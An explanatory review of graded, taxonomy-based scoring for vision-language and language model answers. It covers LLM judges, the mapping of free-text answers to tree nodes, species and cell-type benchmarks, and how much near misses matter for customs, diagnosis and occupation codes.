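Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average score of those answers, divided by 4. For a four-category path like the one to sheepdog, the specificity values equal hierarchical recall with the root counted. So the method still assumes a small tree, but the judge decides case by case whether a parent is close or broad. The method gives no credit for near misses, so the blue-winged warbler scores no better than a cat. The judge is not given the photograph, so it can't check whether the animal labelled "dog" is a samoyed.

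To test the judge, Angheben and colleagues graded the same answers with other models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the same grade 90% of the time on flowers, food and pets, and 92% on cars and aircraft. A small Llama model gave the same grade only 75% and 69% of the time, respectively. Rewording the instructions left agreement at 90% or more. They also checked 100 grades per dataset by hand, but they don't report how often the judge's grades matched human ones, and two language models can make the same mistake.

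Judging is easier when few outcomes are possible. *CLASH* (2025), a test of whether models notice contradictions between an image and a text, sorts answers into four classes. On this test, string matching and language-model judges typically differed by 1 to 3 percentage points, much less than in Conti's tests.

A judge also has to know which categories contain which. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) asked models about 276 pairs of categories, such as whether a cat is a feline, and most did well. But the false alternatives in their example are vehicle, fruit, tool and vegetable, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can tell one family of dragonflies from another.

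### Placing the answer on a node

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues keep the taxonomy and build a program that finds the node for each answer. They use the biological tree behind iNaturalist21, a collection of wildlife photographs, and a second hierarchy from Wikidata, a public database of things and concepts. The Wikidata hierarchy covers the castles, trains and aircraft in an image collection called OVEN.

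Wikidata has "subclass of" links between categories and "instance of" links from individual things to their categories. An entry may have several of each, so Wikidata isn't a tree. The researchers therefore extracted a tree from it by keeping one parent for each entry. If a castle is also a museum and the tree keeps only "castle", an answer of "museum" gets little credit.

The program places an answer in stages, and stops as soon as one succeeds:

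1. It computes the text similarity between the answer and every node's label, and ranks the nodes.
2. It looks for labels that appear whole inside the answer, first among the ten most similar nodes and then in the rest of the tree. If it finds several, it returns the deepest.
3. It looks for labels that share a run of four words with the answer, then three, then two, and again returns the deepest.
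4. If the ten most similar nodes are almost tied, each votes for itself and all its ancestors. The program returns the most specific category with enough votes, so an answer that resembles many kinds of duck equally should land on "ducks".
5. Otherwise, it returns the most similar node.

The code in Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' supplement doesn't match this description of the vote. It checks the highest ancestors first, so with ten equally deep species it would place the answer at the top of the tree.

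The researchers placed 416 answers by hand to check the mapping. The best method chose the exact node for 47% of them and had a hierarchical F1 of 0.80 against the hand-placed nodes. If that F1 is an average over single answers, the misplaced 53% averaged about 0.62, so a typical mistake was in the right region of the tree but not very close to the correct node.

### Synonyms, several names, refusals and missing categories

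A program that matches free-text answers to a taxonomy has to recognize synonyms. iNaturalist21 supplies English and Latin names, so the program can match both "bird" and "Aves". Kisel and colleagues keep a list of interchangeable ImageNet classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". A judge doesn't need such a list, but some biological benchmarks still use fixed synonym maps or show the judge the ancestors of the true category.

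**Several names in one answer.** Suppose that the truth is "sheepdog" and the model writes "sheepdog or poodle". An evaluator could treat this in at least four ways:

| Rule | F1, root counted |
| --- | --- |
| count the answer as wrong | 0 |
| keep one of the two names | 1.00 or 0.75 |
| use their lowest common ancestor, Dog | 0.86 |
| combine the ancestors of both names | 0.89 |

Angheben and colleagues count any answer that offers two alternative labels as wrong, including "robin or cardinal" for a bird, although both are birds. Snæbjarnarson's program finds both labels at the same depth in the taxonomy and keeps the one more similar to the whole answer, which is close to arbitrary. For a single animal, the lowest common ancestor of the two labels seems the fairest choice, because a user who reads "sheepdog or poodle" learns that the animal is a dog and nothing false.

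A refusal such as "I don't know" could be placed at the root, since both are true of everything and tell the user nothing. For a sheepdog, a refusal then scores the same as "animal", which is better than "Siamese" on path distance but worse on F1. Angheben and colleagues' grades also put refusals above wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 refused to name 20.7% of the flowers, foods and pets, and its correctness would have been 0.51 instead of 0.72 if refusals had counted as wrong. Snæbjarnarson's program can't recognise a refusal, because its last stage always returns a node. In one example, the answer to a photograph of a snapdragon appears to be blank, and the program placed it on "animals".

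A category missing from the tree can inflate the score of a wrong answer. The example tree has no terriers, so if a model answers "terrier" for a sheepdog, the nearest node that contains the answer is Dog, which gives an F1 of 0.86. "Poodle" is equally wrong but gets 0.75. Adding an "other dog" leaf under Dog lowers the score for "terrier" to 0.75 too.

The true category can also be missing from the taxonomy. Kisel and colleagues found that 4.3% of the photographs they relabelled showed nothing on ImageNet's list of classes. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 16.4% of these, three times its usual rate. Answering outside the list is arguably right here. Kisel and colleagues count any answer to such a photograph as correct, though leaving these photographs out would be simpler.

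Sometimes the model names an object in the picture other than the labeled one. Conti and colleagues ran an image-tagging program on photographs where the model's answer seemed wrong, and 30% to 60% of those answers matched something else in the image. Mapping methods that use only the label cannot detect this.

### How mapping errors enter the score

An answer can gain or lose credit when the program assigns it to the wrong node in the taxonomy. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues list about 40 answers with the nodes the program chose. In at least four, the answer was true of the animal but the program chose the wrong node. The scores are based on an assumed path of eight categories, the root plus seven biological ranks, which is consistent with the paper's remark that "bird" always has a recall of 0.5.

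| Animal | Answer | Node chosen | Precision, recall | Better node | Precision, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gray petaltail | Dragonfly | skimmers (a different family) | 0.83, 0.63 | dragonflies and damselflies | 1.00, 0.63 |
| Hutton's vireo | bird | perching birds | 1.00, 0.63 | birds | 1.00, 0.50 |
| blue crane | Crane | pelicans, herons and ibises | 0.80, 0.50 | cranes | 1.00, 0.75 |
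| strawberry poison-dart frog | Strawberry poison frog | animals | 1.00, 0.25 | the species itself | 1.00, 1.00 |

The vireo answer gets more recall than it should. The other three lose precision or recall, and the frog answer scores like a guess of "animal" even though it names the exact species. Across the four answers, average recall is 0.50 instead of 0.72, and average precision is 0.91 instead of 1.00. These answers are hand-picked failures, so the loss over a whole test set would be smaller.

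Errors in mapping answers to taxonomy nodes can change how models rank, because they don't lower every model's score equally. An answer that repeats the label word for word nearly always reaches the right node, while a paraphrase or a general term may not. This favors a model that happens to use the taxonomy's wording over an equally accurate one that words its answers differently. The gap between LLaVA-OneVision's strict and mapped scores shows how large such effects can be.

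An overall check like the one on 416 answers can't reveal this kind of bias. A better check is to place a random sample of each model's answers in the taxonomy by hand, then compute the graded score twice, once with the nodes the program chose and once with the hand-placed ones. The difference estimates how much the mapping raises or lowers that model's score. If this difference is as large as the gap between two models' scores, the evaluation can't rank them.

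### Eight models compared

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used their program to score eight vision-language models. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the scores behave. On OVEN, GPT-4 with vision was first on every measure. On the species photographs it was first on all the text-similarity scores and on recall, but third on precision:

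| Model | Exact match | Recall | Rank by recall | Rank by precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with vision | 14.4% | 0.687 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 0.672 | 3 | 5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 4.1% | 0.680 | 2 | 7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 1.3% | 0.654 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.2% | 0.635 | 6 | 1 |
| OmniLMM 3B | 0.9% | 0.666 | 4 | 4 |
| Fuyu | 0.6% | 0.615 | 8 | 6 |
| LLaVA | 0.4% | 0.630 | 7 | 2 |

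This is probably because GPT-4 named species more often, which gave it more chances both to be exactly right and to add false detail. LLaVA almost never named the species, and its listed answers are words like "Plant", "Parrot" and "Dragonfly", which are hard to get wrong. Its recall was still 0.63, about the score for an answer that is correct down to the order but no more specific.

The text-similarity scores miss this difference between models. In the published averages for species, embedding similarity ranks the eight models in the same order as recall, and the other six text scores have Kendall correlations with recall between 0.71 and 0.93. Their correlations with precision all lie between −0.07 and 0. So even where text similarity tracks how much of the true path the answers cover, it doesn't track how much false detail they contain.

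The precision figures contain an error. On OVEN, GPT-4's answers matched the label exactly 78.9% of the time. An exact match has a precision of 1, so GPT-4's average precision should be about 0.79 or higher, but the paper reports 0.168. I would trust the ranking by precision only loosely, and I wouldn't trust the F1 scores computed from these figures at all.

### Prompting for specificity

The prompt partly determines how specific an answer is. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues ran the models with a plain question, and ran five of them again with instructions to be as specific as possible and to guess when unsure. Guessing can raise recall if the guess is right, but lowers precision if it is wrong.

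Angheben and colleagues measured the trade-off on a newer but small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. Correctness and specificity, from the judge's grades, play roughly the roles of precision and recall:

| Instruction | Specificity, flowers, food and pets | Correctness | Specificity, cars and aircraft | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| classify the image | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.919 |
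| be specific | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.652 | 0.890 |
| correctness first, detail only when confident | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.688 | 0.885 |
| do not guess, abstain if unsure | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.637 | 0.902 |
| always give the most specific label | 0.884 | 0.764 | 0.777 | 0.832 |

The rule that suits path distance is to name the most specific category that is probably right, and the third instruction is close to it. The model followed that instruction only loosely. It gave more detail than it did under the plain question, but also more wrong answers, even though it was told to put correctness first.

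Conti and colleagues found that the instruction "Be specific" increased the number of wrong answers across their 13 models. Naming the subject worked better. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object turned an average of 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones. "Be generic" made many correct, specific answers vaguer.

A model that gives a vague answer may still know the specific one. Angheben and colleagues sampled 64 answers per photograph and used the true label to pick the best one. On flowers, food and pets, the share of answers at least as specific as the label rose from 39.5% to 74.2%. They conclude that the model knows more than its usual answers show. That is probably true, but a model guessing among a few similar breeds also has many chances to hit the right one in 64 attempts.

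They then trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs, rewarding any answer at least as specific as the best of its ten attempts at the same photograph. On flowers, food and pets, specificity rose from 0.742 to 0.920 while correctness stayed at about 0.85. On cars and aircraft, specificity rose from 0.555 to 0.818, but wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false model name is for the user than a plain "car".

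## Graded scoring of models that name species, cell types and codes

Species and cell types are good tests of graded scoring on current models because both have established hierarchies and models can name them in free text. Diagnosis, customs and occupation codes also form hierarchies, but a nearly correct code is sometimes useless.

### Naming organisms at eight ranks

Rayeed and colleagues asked their 18 vision-language models 890,000 questions about 100,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of ten groups of organisms, including birds, fish, insects, mosses and conifers. For every photograph, the models had to give the phylum, class, order, family, genus, species, scientific name and common name in their own words. Reptiles had no order question because the reference taxonomy leaves that rank empty. A ninth question offered four common names to choose from. Each model had one attempt at each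 question, with no step-by-step reasoning.

For comparison, the researchers ran BioCLIP-2, a specialist model that matches a photograph to one of about 900,000 species names. They derived its answers at the broader ranks from the species it chose. The table shows exact-match accuracy excluding the species question, which asks for only the second word of the Latin name and for which some answers were cut short.

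| Rank | Average of the 18 models | Best of the 18 | BioCLIP-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phylum | 0.725 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| class | 0.545 | 0.731 | 0.874 |
| order | 0.541 | 0.757 | 0.821 |
| family | 0.382 | 0.612 | 0.775 |
| genus | 0.247 | 0.444 | 0.691 |
| scientific name | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.544 |

BioCLIP-2, the specialist model, is barely more accurate than the best general model at the phylum level, but its lead grows at finer ranks until it is twice as accurate at the level of the scientific name. The comparison favours BioCLIP-2 because it trained on the collection the photographs came from and picks from a list of names, while the other models have to recall the name. Even so, accuracy by rank shows where the general models fall short.

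When InternVL3 grows from 8 to 38 billion parameters, its accuracy rises by 18.7 percentage points for taxonomic class but only 6.5 for scientific name. Unlike InternVL3, Qwen3-VL is less accurate for class in its 32-billion-parameter version than in its 8-billion one (0.615 against 0.680), though the larger version is more accurate for scientific name (0.244 against 0.202).

### Old names for the same organism

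Biologists rename species and rearrange groups, so a model trained on older texts may give an outdated name. The green treefrog, for example, was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*. Strict exact match gives the old name zero, so Rayeed and colleagues also report a "soft" accuracy that accepts it. They match old names to current ones using the GBIF Backbone, a reference taxonomy.

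One old name can correspond to several new ones. The Backbone has split the class Reptilia into four classes: lizards and snakes, turtles, crocodiles, and the tuatara. Soft match accepts "Reptilia" for any of these animals. It does not accept "Crocodylia" for a lizard, even though Crocodylia and the lizard's class are both linked to Reptilia, because Crocodylia is a current name with its own meaning.

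Averaged over the 18 models and two versions of BioCLIP-2, this correction raises accuracy from 0.578 to 0.658 at class and from 0.748 to 0.789 at phylum. The gain at every other rank is 0.007 or less. For reptiles, accuracy over all questions rises from 0.323 to 0.422.

Outdated names also explain why nine of the 18 models were more accurate at order than at class in the strict results, although order is the finer rank. With old names accepted, average accuracy is higher at class (0.658) than at order (0.570), as expected. Much of the apparent weakness at class therefore came from outdated names. An evaluator who used a graded score without first accepting old names could mistake an old name for a near miss.

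### Graded scores for the same answers

The researchers illustrate their graded scores with a photograph of a green treefrog. The table also includes one vague answer, "Anura" (the order of frogs and toads), which is scored by the same formulas. Severity is the number of ranks from the true species up to the lowest common ancestor. Lin similarity here depends on the number of taxa in a group rather than the number of photographs of it.

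| Answer | Soft match | Severity | Wu–Palmer | Lin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Dryophytes cinereus* (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Hyla cinerea* (old name) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| barking treefrog (same genus) | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Anura (true but vague) | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| American toad (same order) | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| house mouse (same phylum) | 0 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

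The vague answer scores much as "mammal" did in the animal tree. Severity gives it the same score as the toad, which is a false answer, and Wu–Palmer ranks it below the barking treefrog, which is also false.

Here are the results for some of the models, averaged over all 890,000 questions. Severity covers only the wrong answers that name something in the taxonomy.

| Model | Exact match | Soft match | Wu–Palmer | Lin | Severity |
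| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioCLIP-2 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.824 | 2.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.503 | 0.518 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.488 | 0.505 | 0.702 | 0.682 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.707 | 0.685 | 2.48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.355 | 0.373 | 0.575 | 0.551 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.594 | 0.573 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 2.49 |
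| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.325 | 0.349 | 0.584 | 0.552 | 2.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.202 | 0.214 | 0.393 | 0.368 | 3.14 |

The gap between general models and the specialist BioCLIP-2 looks smaller on a graded score. The best general model reaches 68% of BioCLIP-2's exact-match accuracy and 86% of its Wu–Palmer similarity. The narrowing is partly real, since many wrong answers are in the right part of the tree, but it also reflects credit that a model can get without using the photograph. A program that answered "Chordata" to every open question would have an average Wu–Palmer similarity of about 0.24 and an exact-match accuracy of about 0.06.

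Wu–Palmer and Lin similarity rank the models in roughly the same order as exact match, but Rayeed and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that the two measures "reorder nothing." On Wu–Palmer, the same eight models stay at the top, but Qwen3-VL-8B overtakes the 32B version, which names more species correctly but makes more mistakes at the broad ranks. Seven models in the middle of the table change places. Llama-3.2-Vision drops from 11th to 15th, and InternVL3.5-8B climbs from 13th to 10th. These models differ little on either measure, so the graded score is much more useful for describing them than for choosing between them.

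Ranking by severity changes the order much more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the mildest errors, although it is tenth in accuracy, and BioCLIP-2 would rank behind nine of the 18 models it easily beats. This is a known weakness of averaging over errors only, which ignores how often a model is wrong. Another problem is that the researchers leave free-text answers that name no taxon, such as "a small brown bird", out of the severity average. The share of such answers ranges from 2.5% to 23.3% across models and tends to be largest for the least accurate ones.

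That may be why Llama-3.2-Vision looks better on severity than on Wu–Palmer. If one average counts its unplaceable answers as zero and the other leaves them out, the two scores cover different sets of answers.

### What severity shows at a single rank

Severity is more informative when the evaluator scores each rank separately. Phyla sit directly below the root in this tree, so a wrong answer to the phylum question has a severity of 1 if it belongs to another phylum, and 0 if it names something inside the right phylum or uses an old name for it. The average severity is the share of wrong answers that belong to another phylum.

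For Llama-3.2-Vision, this average is 0.16. By exact match, the model got the phylum wrong for about 45% of the photographs, but 84% of the wrong answers that the program could place were in the right phylum. The model often gave a class or an outdated name when asked for a phylum, so its main problem was the rank and not the organism, but exact match scores both kinds of error the same.

BioCLIP-2 has a phylum severity of 1.00, the highest in the study. It always answers with the name of a current phylum, so each of its errors must be a different phylum. One version of it labelled a white pine as the white pine barkminer moth. Rayeed and colleagues give a less simple explanation, that BioCLIP-2 makes few errors at this rank and that those are the hard cases.

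For scientific names, average severity ranges from 2.46 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 4.02 for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna. A severity of 2 means that the answer and the truth share a family, 3 an order and 4 a class. So even the better models usually get the genus wrong when they get the species wrong. An answer in the right family could still give a naturalist a useful start, but one that shares only the class is little more useful than "bird".

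Accuracy and severity also diverge between groups of organisms. These figures pool the 18 models with both versions of BioCLIP-2:

| Group | Exact match | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mosses and relatives | 0.246 | 3.40 |
| fish | 0.274 | 2.97 |
| conifers and relatives | 0.321 | 2.42 |
| birds | 0.549 | 2.53 |

Models name birds correctly far more often than conifers, but their mistakes are about equally far from the correct answer in the taxonomy for both groups. Their mistakes about mosses are more frequent and further off. Someone building an app for plant surveys could reasonably show a conifer's probable family when the species is uncertain, but should be more careful about doing so for mosses.

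### Half marks for cell types

Cell types also have a standard hierarchy of names, the Cell Ontology. A single-cell experiment records which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. Software groups cells with similar activity into clusters, and a biologist uses each cluster's marker genes, which are unusually active there, to choose its name from the hierarchy.

GPTCelltype, which Hou and Ji published in 2024, gives the marker genes to GPT-4 and asks for the cell type. In its evaluation, each answer scores 1 if it fully matches the biologists' label, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 if it doesn't match. Later papers adopted this simple scheme, but their definitions of a partial match differ.

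In *CellTypeAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose three candidate cell types, then use a database of gene activity to choose among them. They tested this on nine datasets with 303 cell types from 36 tissues. Under their version of the rule, an answer is a partial match if its broad cell type is the same as the correct answer's or hierarchically related to it. Answering "stromal cell" for a fibroblast scores 0.5, regardless of how many levels separate the two terms.

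They extended the scheme to samples that mix two cell types. If the truth is types A and B, an answer that names A exactly and a relative of B scores 0.75, while an answer that names only B scores 0.5. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either an imprecise answer or a precise answer that omits one of the two types.

*CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes cell types, checks the marker genes against the data and revises its answers over several rounds. It uses a narrower scoring rule, under which an answer is a partial match only if it is a parent or child of the correct term in the Cell Ontology. The paper also compares answers with the truth at the level of broad categories to check biological consistency, but the stated scores depend on the parent-or-child rule.

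Without human help, CellMaster scored an average of 0.602 across nine datasets. On average, this was 0.071 above the best competing tool on each dataset. Short comments from an expert raised the average by another 0.115.

In one of their figures, 2 of the 28 clusters in a set of mouse liver cells were fully correct after the first round and 6 were partly correct. Counting each partial match as half gives a score of (2 + 0.5 × 6) / 28 = 0.179, more than half of which comes from the partial matches. Exact match would give 2/28 = 0.071.

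By the fourth round the score was 0.607, or 17 points out of 28. That total could come from 17 fully matched clusters and 11 misses, or from 6 full matches and 22 partial ones, and a biologist would have much less work to do in the first case. In the fifth round the score fell to 0.482. CellMaster had dropped a key marker gene and labelled a cluster of hepatoblasts as hepatocytes. Hepatoblasts develop into hepatocytes, but neither is a kind of the other, so a hierarchy built on "is a kind of" doesn't include that relationship.

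Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCPILOT*, score their system with the same three values, citing GPTCelltype, and call the result "cluster-level accuracy". Their scPilot framework has a language model reason over the data in several steps. They compare it with a single direct prompt to the same model, OpenAI's o1:

| Dataset | Direct prompt | scPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blood cells | 0.667 | 0.792 |
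| liver | 0.560 | 0.518 |
| retina | 0.474 | 0.728 |
| average | 0.567 | 0.679 |

The 11-point gain, which the paper calls an 11% gain in accuracy, is in the graded score, and the gain in exact matches could be larger or smaller. The datasets are also small enough that a few clusters can change the result. The blood dataset has eight clusters, so its rise of 0.125 equals one cluster going from wrong to right, or two going from wrong to partly right.

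### A language model grading with the ontology in view

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SC-Arena*, replace the three fixed values with a language model's judgement. They give a model a single cell's genes, ordered by activity, and ask for the cell type. GPT-4o-mini then grades the answer from 0 to 5, given the correct type and the path to it from the root of the Cell Ontology. They rescale this grade to a score out of 100.

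On 608 cells, the best general models were DeepSeek-R1 at 40.8 and Kimi-K2 at 40.0. GPT-4o scored 36.3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.6. C2S-Pythia, a much smaller model trained to name cell types, scored 47.3. DeepSeek-R1 did better than C2S-Pythia on BLEU-1, which measures the share of an answer's words that appear in the correct label, scoring 41.6 to C2S-Pythia's 23.7. C2S-Pythia seems to more often name the right kind of cell in words that differ from the label.

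The main results table gives only the graded scores, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 40 means that 40% of the answers were exactly right or that most were only roughly right.

Zhao and colleagues compared the grades with path distance in the ontology and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between grade and closeness, which they take as evidence that the grades reflect biological relatedness. Some agreement was expected because the judge's input included the ontology path. The judge was also instructed to put function and lineage ahead of position in the ontology, which would lower the correlation. When they repeated the benchmark with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the two judges' grades had a rank correlation of 0.67 across all five tasks. Repeating the cell-type grading with a different random seed gave 0.91. The grades are therefore fairly repeatable with one judge, but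 many of them change with a different judge.

Expert ratings would be a more direct test, but the researchers collected them for describing cells and answering scientific questions, not for naming cell types.

### One answer under every scheme

Zhao and colleagues describe a model's answer that is true but two levels too general. The correct cell type is "CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell", and the model answers "natural killer cell". Natural killer cells are immune cells that attack infected cells and tumours, and CD16 and CD56 are proteins that distinguish their subtypes.

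The second column below gives the scores for answering "CD4+ T cell" when the cell is a CD8+ T cell. CD4+ T cells mostly direct other immune cells, while CD8+ T cells kill infected ones.

| Scheme | Two levels too general | Wrong T cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues: same or related broad type | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues: parent or child | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues: their worked example | 0.6 | – |
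| Zhao and colleagues: wording of the instructions | 0.6 or 1 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues' score for the vague answer would be 0.5 or 0, depending on which of the two readings of the GPTCelltype rule an evaluator applies.

Under SC-Arena's instructions, the vague answer could get a 5, the grade for a direct parent or ancestor of the correct type, or a 3, the grade for an answer that is less specific or one to two levels away. The worked example gives it a 3. Taken literally, the ancestor rule would also give a 5 to "cell", which is true of everything in the test. GPT-4o-mini probably wouldn't do that, but the evaluator relies on the model's judgment to prevent it.

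The same instructions give CD4+ and CD8+ T cells as an example of siblings that should score a 5. Mistaking one for the other can therefore score higher than the true but vague answer. That might suit a study that only needs the proportion of T cells in a tumour, but it would be a bad rule for a study of which T cells kill the tumour, because that study has to tell the two types apart.

The parent-or-child rule is less lenient, but its scores depend on how many layers the ontology's editors put between a broad type and its subtypes. Suppose a blood sample has eight clusters: CD4+ and CD8+ T cells, two kinds of monocyte, B cells, natural killer cells, dendritic cells and megakaryocytes. A system that gives only broad names answers "T cell" twice and "monocyte" twice and gets the other four right. It scores 0.50 under exact match and 0.75 with half marks for the right broad type. Under the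 parent-or-child rule, it scores 0.625. "Monocyte" earns half marks because it is directly above its subtypes, but "T cell" earns nothing because the Cell Ontology puts alpha-beta T cell between it and the CD4+ and CD8+ types.

The biologists' labels also vary in detail. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers label the cells they care about finely and the rest coarsely. Their liver dataset has a single label for T cells, while the blood datasets separate CD4+ from CD8+. If a model correctly identifies CD4+ cells in the liver, exact match counts this as wrong and the half-mark schemes give it at most 0.5.

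Scores from these papers are therefore not comparable unless evaluators rescore the answers under one rule. The easiest remedy is to publish the numbers of full and partial matches separately, along with the ontology terms for each answer and its label, so that anyone can apply another rule.

### Where a near miss helps with codes

In diagnosis, customs, occupation and software-weakness codes, the taxonomy is often visible in the code itself. Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading. An evaluator can report accuracy at two, four and six digits without computing any distance. Suppose that the goods are roasted coffee with caffeine, code 0901.21:

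| Answer | Goods | Digits right | Path distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0901.22 | roasted decaffeinated coffee | 4 | 2 |
| 0901.11 | unroasted coffee | 4 | 2 |
| 0902.30 | black tea in small packets | 2 | 4 |
| 2101.11 | coffee extract, such as instant coffee | 0 | 6 |

(Path distance here treats the chapter, heading and subheading as three levels of a tree.)

None of these answers is good enough for a customs declaration, because the duty depends on the full code. Many countries tax roasted coffee more heavily than raw beans, so an error in the last two digits can lead to the wrong payment. An answer with four correct digits is useful to a human classifier as a first draft, because only a few subheadings remain to check. For trade statistics by chapter, two correct digits are as good as the exact code. The hierarchy does not always reflect similarity. Instant coffee gets the largest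 distance in the table, even though it has more in common with roasted coffee than tea does.

The seriousness of an error in a diagnosis code also depends on how the code is used. A public health agency counting heart attacks needs the right family of codes but not the final digits, while an insurer may reject a claim with an incomplete code. The US version of the International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for fractures of the left and right forearm, which are close together in the hierarchy. Confusing the two hardly matters to a researcher counting fractures, but it matters a great deal to a surgeon who relies on the record.

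Graded scoring also makes little difference unless some categories are similar enough to confuse. In Falis and colleagues' CoPHE test, which covered only the most frequent diagnosis codes, credit for related codes added little. This may be because frequent codes are often in different families, which leaves few chances for near misses. Credit for related codes could add much more on the full list of codes.

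How much an error in an occupation code matters depends on which group boundary it crosses. The international classification of occupations puts general practitioners and specialist doctors in the same group of doctors, so confusing them has no effect on a survey that compares broad occupational groups. It puts nursing professionals and nursing associate professionals in different major groups, which are defined partly by skill level. The two jobs are similar, and a short job description may not distinguish them, but they are as far apart as the hierarchy allows. The resulting large penalty is appropriate for a study of skill levels but would be excessive for a job-matching website.

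When a model mislabels a software flaw, a near miss can still point a developer to the right repair but mislead someone deciding which flaw to fix first. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming flaws, lists "out-of-bounds write" and "out-of-bounds read" under the same parent. In both cases, a program accesses memory outside the area it should use. A developer given the wrong one of these labels will still look for a missing length check, which is usually the right repair. But a write can let an attacker take control of the program, while a read more often leaks data.
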